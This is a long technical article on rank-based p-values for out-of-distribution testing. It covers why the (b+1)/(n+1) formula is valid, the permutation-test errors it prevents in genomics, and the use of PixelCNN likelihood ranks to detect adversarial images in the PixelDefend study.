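# Testing for out-of-distribution inputs with a finite reference set: rank-based p-values and the +1 correction

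## The test, the formula and the proof that it is valid

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a new input comes from the same source as the data used to build a system. A model trained on chest X-rays may receive a picture of a knee, and a fraud filter tuned on last year's card payments may receive a new kind of purchase. The system will usually produce an answer anyway, so a separate check on the input is useful.

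The usual check computes a score, a number that is larger when the input looks more unusual. It might be the distance from the input to the nearest training example, or one minus a classifier's confidence in its top label. Scores have no natural scale, so 7.3 might be routine for one detector and unusual for another. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026), a guide to a software package, notes that practitioners often choose the threshold for flagging an input by intuition or by looking at a plot. They then don't know how often it will flag normal inputs by mistake.

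An old and simple way to put any score on a scale is to rank it among the scores of a finite set of examples known to be normal.

### Nineteen reference scores

Suppose a hospital has 19 ordinary chest X-rays that were not used to build its detector. It runs the detector on all 19 and keeps the scores. These images are the reference set, which many papers call the calibration set. A new image then scores higher than all 19.

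The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that the new image comes from the same distribution as the other 19. If that is true, each of the 20 images is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one does is 1 in 20. A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. Here it is 1/20, or 0.05.

If three of the 19 reference images had scored at least as high as the new one, the p-value would have been 4/20. In general, with n reference scores of which b are at least as large as the new score,

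p = (b + 1)/(n + 1).

A small p is evidence that the new input is out-of-distribution. To get a yes-or-no decision, the hospital picks a level α in advance, say 0.05, and flags the input whenever p ≤ α.

The formula has several names because statisticians arrived at it while working on different problems. The term "rank p-value" covers all of them. When the reference scores are simulated, the result is called a Monte Carlo p-value, which *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces to a suggestion by the statistician Barnard in 1963. In conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching error guarantees to the output of machine-learning models, the same number is called a conformal p-value. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses it to test new inputs against a clean reference set, which is the problem considered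 here.

The hospital wants p to be valid. A p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, the probability that it is at most α is no greater than α, for every α. Flagging inputs with p ≤ 0.05 then produces false alarms on at most 5% of normal inputs, averaged over random draws of the reference set. The rate can be higher for a particular reference set, which becomes important with image-classifier benchmarks.

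### Why every rank is equally likely

Formally, "nothing singles out the new one" means that the random variables are exchangeable: reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool.

The ranking argument does not require independence, though. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the example of two bits that come out as 00 or 11 with probability 1/8 each and as 01 or 10 with probability 3/8 each. The bits are dependent because they tend to disagree, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, describes a more practical case, in which the same random quantity is added to every one of a set of independent measurements.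 For example, twenty X-rays from a machine whose exposure is off by some unknown amount are dependent because they share the error. The ranking argument still works if the new image shares that error too, but exchangeability fails if the new image comes from a second machine with an error of its own.

The n reference examples and the new input have n + 1 scores in total, and we assume for now that no two are equal. If we know the list of values but not which example has which score, then under exchangeability all (n + 1)! ways of assigning the values to the examples are equally likely. The new input receives the kth largest value in n! of these assignments, because the remaining n values can go to the n reference examples in any order. The probability that the new input has the kth largest score is therefore n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1), for every k from 1 to n + 1.

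If the new input has the kth largest score, exactly k − 1 reference scores lie above it. So b = k − 1 and p = k/(n + 1), and p is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The number of these values that do not exceed α is (n + 1)α rounded down, written ⌊(n + 1)α⌋. Hence

P(p ≤ α) = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Nothing in this argument involves the shape of the score distribution, and n does not have to be large.

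Phipson and Smyth reach the same result by a longer road, which is worth following because it shows where the uncertainty goes. Let q be the probability that a fresh normal input would score at least as high as the new one. An operator who knew q could use it directly as the p-value. With continuous scores q is uniform between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis: 5% of normal inputs lie in the top 5%, and so on. Given q, each independent reference score beats the new one with probability q, so b has a binomial distribution. Averaging over q from 0 to 1 gives

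P(b) = ∫ (n choose b) q^b (1 − q)^(n − b) dq = 1/(n + 1)

for every b from 0 to n. The count b is uniform, as before. This derivation needs independent reference scores, which the counting argument does not. But it makes plain that p has to allow for luck in the reference set as well as luck in the new input.

Real scores sometimes tie, for instance when a classifier's confidence saturates at 1.000 for half its inputs. The definition of b includes reference scores equal to the new one, so ties can only raise the p-value, and the test remains valid. To prove this, suppose we break ties among the n + 1 examples at random. The ranks are then distinct, so the counting argument applies and the resulting p-value, p*, is uniform on the grid. Random tie-breaking may rank only some of the tied reference examples ahead of the new input, whereas b counts all of them. So p is never smaller than p*, and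 p ≤ α can happen only when p* ≤ α, which has probability at most α.

If b counted only strictly larger scores, ties could make the test invalid. A broken detector that gives every input the same score would then always produce b = 0, and with 19 reference examples the hospital would flag every patient at the 5% level.

### Why the 1 goes both above and below

The test uses the rank p-value even though it is a biased estimate of q. *Simulation and permutation test P-values*, a chapter of teaching notes, shows that its average is q + (1 − q)/(n + 1), which is always a little too high. The plain fraction of reference scores at least as large as the new one, b/n, is an unbiased estimate of q.

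But the test has to keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, and an unbiased estimate of q does not generally do that. For example, an operator who knew that a normal input had q = 0.10 would not flag it at the 5% level. With n = 50, however, b/n is at most 0.05 whenever b is 0, 1 or 2, which happens about 11% of the time for this input. Inputs with q just under 0.05 sometimes go unflagged because b/n is too high, but q cannot go below 0, so there are fewer inputs on that side and the two errors do not cancel.

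When there are no ties, b is uniform on 0, 1, …, n, so the exact false-alarm rate of any such formula is the number of values of b that lead to a flag, divided by n + 1. The percentages below are for α = 0.05.

| Formula | Exact false-alarm rate | n = 19 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b/n | (⌊nα⌋ + 1)/(n + 1) | 5.0% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| b/(n + 1) | (⌊(n + 1)α⌋ + 1)/(n + 1) | 10.0% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
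| (b + 1)/n | ⌊nα⌋/(n + 1) | 0.0% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| (b + 1)/(n + 1) | ⌊(n + 1)α⌋/(n + 1) | 5.0% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Adding 1 only to the denominator is the worst choice. Rounding a number down and then adding 1 always gives a larger number, so the false-positive rate of b/(n + 1) exceeds α for every n and every α below 1. This mistake is easy to make. Bates and colleagues define the p-value correctly in their equations, but the caption of their opening figure describes b/(n + 1).

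The plain fraction b/n appears to work at n = 19 and n = 99, but only because of how those sizes line up with α = 0.05. If n stays at 19 and α is lowered to 0.01, the false-alarm rate is still 5%, because a new score above all the reference scores gives b/n = 0, which is below any α the operator could choose. Phipson and Smyth point out that the false-alarm rate of b/n never drops below 1/(n + 1), however strict α is. Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, call the formula very dangerous for this reason. The problem is worst when researchers run thousands of tests at very small α, as in genomics.

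Adding 1 only to the numerator, which gives (b + 1)/n, is safe because the false-positive rate, ⌊nα⌋/(n + 1), is always below α. But this p-value is larger than it needs to be, and it exceeds 1 when b = n, although a probability cannot. It also loses flags at the sample sizes where (b + 1)/(n + 1) works best. With n = 19 and α = 0.05, for example, it never flags anything.

The formula adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator to count the new input. The denominator counts all n + 1 examples in the ranking, and the numerator counts those whose scores are at least as large as the new input's, which includes the new input itself. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), which uses the formula on particle-collision data, says the correction makes the guarantee hold for finite samples and prevents a p-value of exactly zero.

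### When the rate falls short of α

Without ties, the test is exact (its false-alarm rate equals α) when (n + 1)α is a whole number. For α = 0.05, this means n = 19, 39, 59 and so on. At other sizes the test is conservative, meaning it is still valid but its false-alarm rate is below α. With 50 reference scores, (n + 1)α is 51 × 0.05 = 2.55, which rounds down to 2, so the false-alarm rate is 2/51, or about 3.9%. The test therefore detects fewer out-of-distribution inputs than it could at the 5% rate the operator agreed to tolerate.

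A larger reference set can even make the test less likely to flag an out-of-distribution input. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, rewrite the rule as a cutoff on the count, so the test flags an input when b ≤ ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1. At α = 0.05 this cutoff is 0 for every n from 19 to 38. The new score must then exceed every reference score, and each extra reference example is one more chance for it to fail. If only 1% of normal inputs would score as high as a given out-of-distribution input, the test flags that input with probability 83% at n = 19 and 68% at n = 38. At n = 39 the cutoff rises to 1 and the probability rises to 94%.

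Cha and colleagues prove the result for permutation tests, whose reference scores come from random reshufflings of the data, but the binomial arithmetic is the same. Power, the probability of flagging an input that really is out-of-distribution, follows a sawtooth as n grows, with infinitely many drops. For levels of 10%, 5% and 1%, its local peaks occur at exactly the sizes for which (n + 1)α is a whole number. Each drop is at most of order 1/√n, so the drops hardly matter for large reference sets, but for small ones they are a good reason to collect 99 examples rather than 100.

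The p-value also cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.0196 with 50 reference scores. A test at α = 0.01 would then flag nothing, however unusual the input. A level of 0.01 needs at least 99 reference scores, and a level of 0.001 needs at least 999. A different ranking formula would not help, because one normal input in n + 1 ranks top by chance, and its rank is the same as that of a real anomaly. This limit matters most when normal data are scarce because, as Hennhöfer and colleagues note, every example held back for the reference set is one fewer for fitting the detector.

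### Filling the gaps with a lottery

Randomisation can remove both the conservatism and the floor. Let a be the number of reference scores strictly larger than the new one, t the number equal to it, and U a random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the scores. The randomised p-value is

(a + U(1 + t))/(n + 1).

Suppose n = 19, three reference scores are higher than the new score, and four are tied with it. The ordinary p-value counts all seven, so it is (1 + 7)/20 = 8/20. The randomised p-value is drawn uniformly between 3/20 and 8/20.

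Under the null hypothesis this p-value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, with or without ties. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) gives a short proof. If g of the n + 1 pooled scores share a value and B scores are higher, then by exchangeability the new input's score has that value with probability g/(n + 1). When it does, a = B and t = g − 1, so the randomised p-value is uniform on the interval from B/(n + 1) to (B + g)/(n + 1). The length of this interval equals the probability of landing in it. The intervals for the different values cover 0 to 1 without gaps or overlaps, so the p-value is uniform overall.

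With 50 untied reference scores and α = 0.05, the randomised test always flags an input when b is 0 or 1, and flags it when b is 2 only if U ≤ 0.55. The false-alarm rate is (2 + 0.55)/51, which is exactly 0.05.

To see how much detection this recovers, Deng and Fu drew one reference sample of 50 from a standard normal distribution, then 200,000 out-of-distribution scores from a normal distribution shifted up by 1.5. At the 5% level, the ordinary p-value flagged 37.1% of the shifted scores and the randomised one 41.9%. A test using the true distribution of in-distribution scores flagged 44.1%. With a reference sample of 500, both rank-based versions flagged about 46.5%. They exceeded 44.1% only because that particular sample also produced a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. These figures come from one reference sample of each size, so they illustrate the effect but do not measure how large it typically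 is.

Deng and Fu show that an exactly uniform p-value cannot be improved, because any number that is never larger than it, and sometimes smaller, is no longer valid. Small changes to the randomization can also make it invalid. One variant spreads U over the gap down to the next value that the ordinary p-value could have taken with the same reference set, instead of over the block of ties. In an example with three reference scores and many ties, that variant falls at or below 0.75 with probability 0.763, which is more than the 0.75 that validity allows. Another variant, for testing several inputs at once, assigns the smallest random numbers to the highest scores, and it is invalid even when there are no ties.

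The drawback of the randomized version is that two runs on the same input can give different results. If a bank blocks a customer's payment, for example, a random number is a poor explanation for the decision. Hemerik and Goeman say the choice between the two versions depends on the context, and the ordinary version is still more common.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the n + 1 examples are exchangeable under the null hypothesis and that the score function treats them alike. Exchangeability is an assumption about how the examples were generated, and no calculation on the scores can establish it. Data that arrive in time order often violate it because their position in the sequence carries information.

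The designer can ensure that the score function meets its condition, usually by fixing the function with other data before using the reference set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that these other data need not be independent of the reference set, as long as the reference examples and the new input are exchangeable given everything used to construct the score function. Alternatively, the score can depend on all n + 1 examples, including the new input, if it ignores their order. This uses the data more fully but usually requires refitting the detector for every new input.

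The proof fails if the score depends on the reference set but not, in the same way, on the new input. Suppose the hospital scores an image by its distance to the nearest image in the reference set. Every reference image is at distance zero from itself, while every new image, even a normal one, is at some positive distance. So b is always 0 and p is always 1/(n + 1). With 19 reference images, p is always 0.05, and a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on every normal input. To fix this, the hospital can pool all n + 1 images and score each by its distance to the nearest of the others, which treats them all alike.

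Milder versions are harder to spot. Kuchibhotla discusses centring, where the analyst subtracts an average from every measurement. This preserves exchangeability if the average is taken over all n + 1 examples or over separate data, but not if it is taken over the reference examples alone. Even then, the p-value is unaffected if the score is the centred measurement itself, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranks. But if the score is the absolute distance from that average, normal new inputs look more unusual than they are, because the average was computed from the reference examples and so tends to lie closer to them. A detector trained on its own reference set has the same problem, often on a larger scale.

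The proof holds whatever distribution the scores have, known or unknown, and the detector can be a neural network that nobody understands. The proof also holds when the reference set is small, although the p-values are then coarse, and when the score is poor at separating out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones.

That last freedom means that validity does not guarantee power. If a random-number generator replaces the detector, the n + 1 scores are still exchangeable and p is still uniform on its grid, so the test flags at most 5% of normal inputs, but it also flags at most 5% of all other inputs. A constant score flags nothing, since b = n and p = 1 every time. A score that is lower for knees than for chests can appear to work on normal data, with false alarms at the expected rate, and still give a knee a p-value near 1. A large p-value is therefore weak evidence that an input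 is normal. It shows only that the input's score was not unusually high, and how informative that is depends on which score is used.

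## Genomics: what goes wrong when a p-value can be zero

Genomics laboratories often make their reference scores by shuffling the labels on data they already have. Suppose a laboratory measures a gene's activity in ten tissue samples, five from tumours and five from healthy tissue. The score is the mean activity in the tumour samples minus the mean in the healthy ones. To see whether that score is unusual, the laboratory repeatedly shuffles the tumour and healthy labels among the ten samples and recomputes the score each time. The scores from the shuffled labels form the reference set, and the score from the true labels takes the place of the new input.

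The null hypothesis is that the gene's activity has the same distribution in both kinds of tissue. The labels then carry no information, so the true labelling is no more likely than any other to give the highest score. A test that compares the true labelling with shuffled ones is called a permutation test. A Monte Carlo test instead simulates new data under the null hypothesis.

### How an estimate came to pass for a p-value

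When Ronald Fisher described the permutation test in 1935, he assumed that the analyst would go through every possible relabelling. Ten samples in two groups of five can be relabelled in 252 ways, but forty samples in two groups of twenty can be relabelled in about 138 billion. In 1957 Meyer Dwass proposed the "almost obvious procedure" of examining a random selection of the relabellings, and calculated bounds on the resulting loss of power. Barnard suggested the Monte Carlo test in 1963.

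According to Phipson and Smyth, all three gave an expression for the exact p-value, but none of the expressions was practical to compute at the time, and later writers largely forgot the results on random draws. Statisticians later learned from the bootstrap and other resampling methods to treat a set of resampled scores as an estimate of a distribution. This led naturally to estimating the tail probability by b/n, which several textbooks recommended. A 2004 review gave confidence intervals for permutation p-values, as if the p-value were an unknown quantity that could be estimated more precisely with more shuffles.

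The older formula survived in some fields. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, on a method for finding clusters on a map, credits Dwass with the Monte Carlo test and divides the rank of the real score by one more than the number of simulations. In genetics, b/n was common. *Monte Carlo P-values in Sib-pair* (2011), the notes to a genetics program, gives b/n as the p-value. It calls geneticists "great consumers" of such p-values and reports that they accounted for 17% of the first 500 search results for the term. Phipson and Smyth found nearly 8,000 genomic articles that mentioned permutation tests and judged, without giving a count, that most published permutation p-values were too small by about 1/n.

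### Where the extra false alarms come from

With n = 20 and α = 0.05, b/n has a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, as the comparison of formulas showed. Let q again be the true tail probability, here the chance that a random shuffle scores at least as high as the true labels. If q is 0.03, b/n misses the gene 12% of the time, and if q is 0.08, b/n flags it 52% of the time. Values of q below 0.05 contribute 4.5 percentage points of the 9.5%, slightly less than the 5 they would contribute if q were known. Values above 0.05 contribute the other 5.0 points, and would contribute none if q were known.

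For most significance levels near 1, the error reverses and b/n flags too rarely, but nobody tests at those levels.

### Thirty discoveries in pure noise

With enough shuffles, the problem is negligible when testing a single gene at α = 0.05. At n = 1,000, the false-alarm rate of b/n is 51/1,001, or 5.1%.

Phipson and Smyth consider a laboratory that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. If no gene differs between the two groups, the chance that none of a gene's shuffled scores reaches its unshuffled score is 1 in 1,001. About 30 genes will therefore have b = 0 and a reported p-value of exactly zero.

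A laboratory that runs so many tests will normally use a stricter cutoff. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides α by the number of tests m to keep the chance of any false alarm at or below α. Here the cutoff becomes 0.05/30,000, or about 0.0000017. All 30 p-values of zero would pass this or any other cutoff, and they would also pass procedures that control the false discovery rate. The 30 false alarms would top the laboratory's list, ahead of any gene with a real but moderate effect.

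With the +1, the same genes get p = 1/1,001 and the laboratory flags nothing. To flag even one gene after a Bonferroni correction, it needs n + 1 to be at least 600,000, which means 18 billion shuffles over the whole study. With that many shuffles, b/n is also valid, because a gene passes only when b = 0, which has probability 1/600,000. With fewer, b/n lets the laboratory report discoveries before it has the evidence for them.

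A smaller error can do similar damage. In another of their examples, a laboratory tests 50,000 genes and understates each p-value by only 1/50,000, roughly the error that b/n makes with 50,000 shuffles. The Bonferroni cutoff is one in a million, but b = 0 occurs about once in 50,000 tests. If the genes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63% instead of 5%. The relative error is what matters at such strict cutoffs, and a p-value of zero has a relative error of 100% however many shuffles the laboratory runs.

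### Paying for very small p-values

Some laboratories do run the large number of shuffles needed. *Age and diet shape the genetic architecture of body weight*, a study of mice, used the +1 formula and allowed up to 100 million shuffles for each genetic variant. To reduce computation, it stopped shuffling for a variant once ten shuffled scores had reached the observed one. That takes about 20 shuffles for a variant with q = 0.5 and about ten million for one with q of one in a million, so nearly all the computing goes to variants that might be significant.

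The mouse study fixed its stopping rule in advance. An analyst who instead monitors (b + 1)/(n + 1) and stops as soon as it falls below α will raise too many false alarms, because every extra shuffle is another chance for it to fall below α. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) uses p-values that stay valid whenever the analyst stops. The laboratory can then stop testing a gene as soon as its multiple-testing procedure has accepted or rejected it.

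Shuffling costs only computer time. A hospital that wants a smaller p-value for an X-ray has to find more normal X-rays.

### When the same shuffle comes up twice

Most genomics programs draw each shuffle independently, so the same relabelling can come up more than once, and the true labelling can be drawn as one of the shuffles. This makes (b + 1)/(n + 1) slightly larger than the exact p-value.

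Let N be the number of distinct scores that relabelling can produce, including the true one. For the ten tissue samples N is 252. Under the null hypothesis the true score is equally likely to have any rank k, from 1 for the highest to N for the lowest. Given k, each shuffle scores at least as high with probability k/N, so b has a binomial distribution. The exact p-value is the probability of a count of b or fewer, averaged over the possible ranks:

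p_exact = (1/N) Σ F(b; n, k/N), summed over k = 1, …, N,

where F(b; n, q) is the probability of at most b successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability q. Phipson and Smyth note that this is essentially a result of Dwass's, which they had not seen in any paper since.

Averaging F over every q between 0 and 1 would give (b + 1)/(n + 1). The sum replaces that continuous range with N steps and evaluates F at the upper end of each one. Since F falls as q rises, the sum comes out lower, by roughly 1/(2N). Phipson and Smyth's figures for the five-against-five comparison, with 100 shuffles, show the size of the gap:

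| b | b/n | Exact p-value | (b + 1)/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0178 | 0.0198 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.0475 | 0.0495 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0574 | 0.0594 |

At the 5% level, only b/n flags a gene with b = 5, and the other two agree on every row. The gap between those two vanishes with larger samples because N grows so fast. Phipson and Smyth still recommend considering the exact value when n is more than a negligible fraction of N. Their function permp, in the R package statmod, computes it.

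When N is very small, the exact formula can give strange p-values. If the laboratory ignores the direction of the difference, swapping the two groups leaves the score unchanged and N falls to 126. With 1,000 shuffles and b = 0, the +1 formula gives 0.001 and the exact formula about 0.000003. The exact value is valid, but b can be 0 only if all 1,000 draws from the 126 labellings miss the true one, so the p-value mostly reflects an unlikely run of random draws. Scoring all 126 labellings is better, and gives a p-value of at least 1/126, or 0.008. The +1 is then unnecessary, as *How do my distributions differ* points out, because the true labelling is already among the 126.

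Drawing shuffles without repeats makes (b + 1)/(n + 1) an exact p-value and gives the test more power for the same n. Phipson and Smyth prefer this method but had never seen it in the genomics literature. They attribute its absence to the surprising difficulty of programming it.

### Which shuffles are allowed

Hemerik and Goeman found a gap in Phipson and Smyth's proof. The proof treats shuffled scores as independent draws from the null distribution, as simulated scores are, but shuffled scores all come from the same data. For the ranking to be fair, the allowed shuffles must form a mathematical group, meaning that doing one after another, or undoing one, gives another allowed shuffle. The set of all relabellings meets this condition, so the +1 formula is valid for random draws from it, with or without repeats.

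Some researchers have used only balanced relabellings, in which each new group takes half its members from each old group. This is intuitively appealing because it mixes the groups thoroughly. Suppose samples 1 to 4 are tumours and 5 to 8 are healthy. One balanced relabelling puts 1, 2, 5 and 6 in the tumour group, and another puts 1, 2, 5 and 7 there. These two differ by a single swap, while the true labelling is two swaps away from every balanced one. The true labelling is therefore not interchangeable with its reference set even when the gene has no effect, so the test raises too many false alarms, even with the +1 correction.

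Shuffling genes instead of samples carries a similar risk. Genes are usually not independent of one another, so Phipson and Smyth advise shuffling samples when either is possible.

### The objection that the +1 is biased

Brainder's *Biased, as it should be*, a post on a neuroimaging blog, relays an objection to the correction from the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso. They argue that if the gene differs between the groups, the true score does not come from the same distribution as the shuffled ones, so it should not be included in the reference distribution. If the gene does not differ, all relabellings are equally probable, and there is no reason to single out the true one for inclusion.

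The first half of this is correct about the distribution, but validity depends only on what happens under the null hypothesis. When the gene does differ, including the true score raises the p-value by at most 1/(n + 1), which reduces power somewhat but adds no false alarms. As for the second half, the true labelling is special because it is the one being tested, and the ranking has to include it just as it includes a new X-ray.

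Brainder defends the bias by showing what happens without it. If q is 0.01, the chance that b/n equals zero is 90% with 10 shuffles, 37% with 100 and 0.004% with 1,000. A researcher would then be most likely to get a p-value of zero, the strongest possible result, by running the fewest shuffles.

The notes in *Simulation and permutation test P-values* resolve much of the disagreement by separating two uses of (b + 1)/(n + 1). It is an upwardly biased estimate of the p-value from a full enumeration, but it is also a valid p-value for a test that includes the random draw of shuffles as part of the procedure. Someone who only wants to estimate q can reasonably use b/n, as long as they do not then compare it with α.

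### Fixing the software

Eight months after Phipson and Smyth's article appeared, Oostenveld (2011), in *montecarlo p value should never be zero*, reported the problem as a bug in FieldTrip, a program for analysing brain recordings. The proposed fix was to add one to both the count and the number of shuffles. Saskia Haegens announced the fix on 1 February 2012, except that FieldTrip could still return zero when it went through every relabelling. A full enumeration should never give zero, because it includes the true labelling, whose score is at least as high as itself. The formula in the bug report counts only strictly larger scores, which would explain why the true score was not counted.

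SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python, now adds one to both numbers whenever it draws the shuffles at random. The correction also appears in work on testing AI systems. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a paper on models that score other AI models' answers, includes Phipson and Smyth's result as a lemma.

Genomics researchers have not settled on one formula. *Analytical choices drive toxicogenomic potency estimates*, published in September 2026, used the +1 correction. But methods for inferring which cells signal to each other commonly shuffle the cell labels 1,000 times and use the plain proportion as the p-value, according to *Sctensor detects many-to-many cell–cell interactions from single cell RNA-sequencing data*. At a fixed cutoff of 0.01, this raises the false-alarm rate only slightly, to 11/1,001 or 1.1%, but a p-value of zero stays significant after any later correction for the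 number of cell pairs tested.

*A Shared Systemic Metabolic Signature Across the Neurological Disease Spectrum* (August 2026) computed p-values as b/n from 10,000 shuffles but reported any zero as p < 0.0001, citing Phipson and Smyth. That is accurate, because the +1 formula gives 1/10,001 when b is 0. When b is 1, however, b/n gives 0.0001 and the +1 formula gives 2/10,001, almost twice as much.

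## Detecting adversarial images by the rank of their likelihood

An attacker can often make an image classifier mistake a ship for a frog by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Song, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, suggested that these images are out-of-distribution even though they look normal. On this view, natural images almost never contain such patterns of pixel values, so the classifier had nothing similar to learn from. They tested the idea with the rank p-value, an early use of it in machine-learning security. They used the scores of 50,000 training images as the reference, whereas a genetics laboratory gets its reference scores by shuffling labels.

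### Scoring an image by its probability

The scores came from a PixelCNN, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible image. It works through the image row by row, and for each pixel it gives the probability of every possible value, given the pixels before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Training adjusts the network to give the training images the highest probabilities it can. The likelihood of an image x is the probability p(x) that the network gives it.

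These probabilities are tiny, so researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values in the image. Each image here has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The PixelCNN averaged about 3.0 bits per dimension on images it had not trained on, so a typical image had a probability of about 2⁻⁹²⁰⁰. Less probable images have more bits per dimension, so this number can be used directly as a score.

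### The permutation argument

Let X′ be the new image and X₁, …, X_N the training images. Let T be the number of training images that are no more probable than X′. If T is small, nearly all the training images are more probable than X′.

Song and colleagues then imagine swapping the new image with a training image. Let T_i be the count that X_i would get if it were the new image and X′ took its place in the training set. Under the null hypothesis all N + 1 images come from one distribution, so every T_i has the same distribution as T. The p-value is the share of the N + 1 counts, T itself included, that are no larger than T:

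p = (number of i with T_i ≤ T, plus 1)/(N + 1).

This simplifies. If X_i is less probable than X′, then T includes every image that T_i includes, and X_i as well, so T_i < T. If X_i is more probable, T_i includes everything in T and also X′, so T_i > T. If the two are equally probable, T_i = T. The images with T_i ≤ T are therefore exactly the ones that T counts, and

p = (T + 1)/(N + 1).

This is the rank p-value with n = N and b = T. With 50,000 training images, it can be as small as 0.00002.

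### What the test caught

The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Song and colleagues altered test images in five ways, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. One method added random noise. The other four (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner) used the classifier's internals to search for changes that cause errors. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92% on clean images to 87% with random noise, 15% with FGSM and 6% or less with the other three.

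A histogram of the altered images' p-values is flat if those images rank like training images, and piles up near zero if they are less probable. The histograms were furthest from flat for random noise, FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes. They were closer to flat for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, but still clearly different from it. Detection curves, which plot the share of altered images flagged against the share of normal images flagged, showed the same ordering.

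Of 10,000 images with random noise, 9,874 scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of the 10,000 clean ones. A threshold at that score would catch 98.7% of the noisy images at a false-alarm rate of 1.75%. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, repeated the experiment with a BIM-type attack and caught 99.7% of the attack images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

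But the classifier still labelled most of the noisy images correctly, so nearly all of these alarms were for images that did little harm. Song and colleagues reply that robustness to noise depends on the classifier. They describe one that gives a random label to any image above 4.5 bits per dimension, and estimate that it would be 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones.

### Training images as the reference set

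Song and colleagues also computed p-values for the clean test images. The histogram was almost flat, which they took as a sign that the PixelCNN generalises well. If the model had only memorised its training images, it would give new images much lower probabilities, and their p-values would cluster near zero.

If training raised the probabilities of the N training images but not that of the new image, the p-values are not guaranteed to be valid, because the N + 1 scores are not exchangeable even if the images are.

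Suppose a model would give 19 images the scores 2.1, 2.2, and so on up to 3.9 if it had not trained on them, and that a new normal image has a 1 in 20 chance of falling in each of the 20 gaps below, between and above these scores. A test at the 5% level flags the new image only if it scores above 3.9, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. Now suppose that training the model on the 19 images lowers each of their scores by 0.3 and leaves the scores of other images unchanged. The highest reference score is then 3.6. Four of the 20 original gaps lie above 3.6, so the false-alarm rate rises to 20%. If the reference set were 19 held-out images instead, their scores would not drop and the rate would still be 5%.

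Even a very simple density model can overfit enough to matter. For example, suppose we fit a normal distribution to 99 training points, each with 1,000 independent coordinates of variance 1, by centring it on their average. A point's score is then its squared distance from the centre, which averages 1,000 × 98/99, or about 990, for the training points and 1,000 × 100/99, or about 1,010, for a fresh point. This 2% gap raises the false-alarm rate at the 5% level to about 12%.

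The effect was probably smaller for the PixelCNN, since the histogram for clean test images was nearly flat. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) report that Glow, a density model of a different design, averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its CIFAR-10 training images and 3.464 on test images. The PixelCNN's scores on test images had a standard deviation of roughly 0.7, judging by how many exceeded 4.5. If the gap between its training and test averages was like Glow's, and its scores were roughly normally distributed, a test at the 5% level would have given about 620 false alarms in 10,000 images instead of 500, a difference that is easy to miss in a histogram.

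The detection curves could not have revealed this problem, because Song and colleagues used training images as the normal examples. Training images ranked among themselves have uniform p-values by construction, so the curves show the detection rate at each nominal level α, whatever the false-alarm rate is on fresh images.

The two uses of the p-value need different reference sets. To check for overfitting, the reference images must be training images, and a flat histogram is then informative because overfitting would make it uneven. To control false alarms, the reference images must be held out, and the p-values of normal images are then uniform however badly the model has overfitted. Even with training images as the reference, a flat histogram shows only that the model has overfitted little. A PixelCNN with random weights would also produce one, because it has learned nothing from either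 set.

### When unusual images are too probable

Song and colleagues observed in their conclusion that the PixelCNN was good at detecting changes that made an image less probable, but not changes that made it more probable.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and scored images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. One of the models, Glow, averaged 2.389 bits per dimension on the house numbers, more than one bit lower than its average on CIFAR-10. It therefore assigned the house numbers a much higher likelihood than the kind of image it was trained on. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

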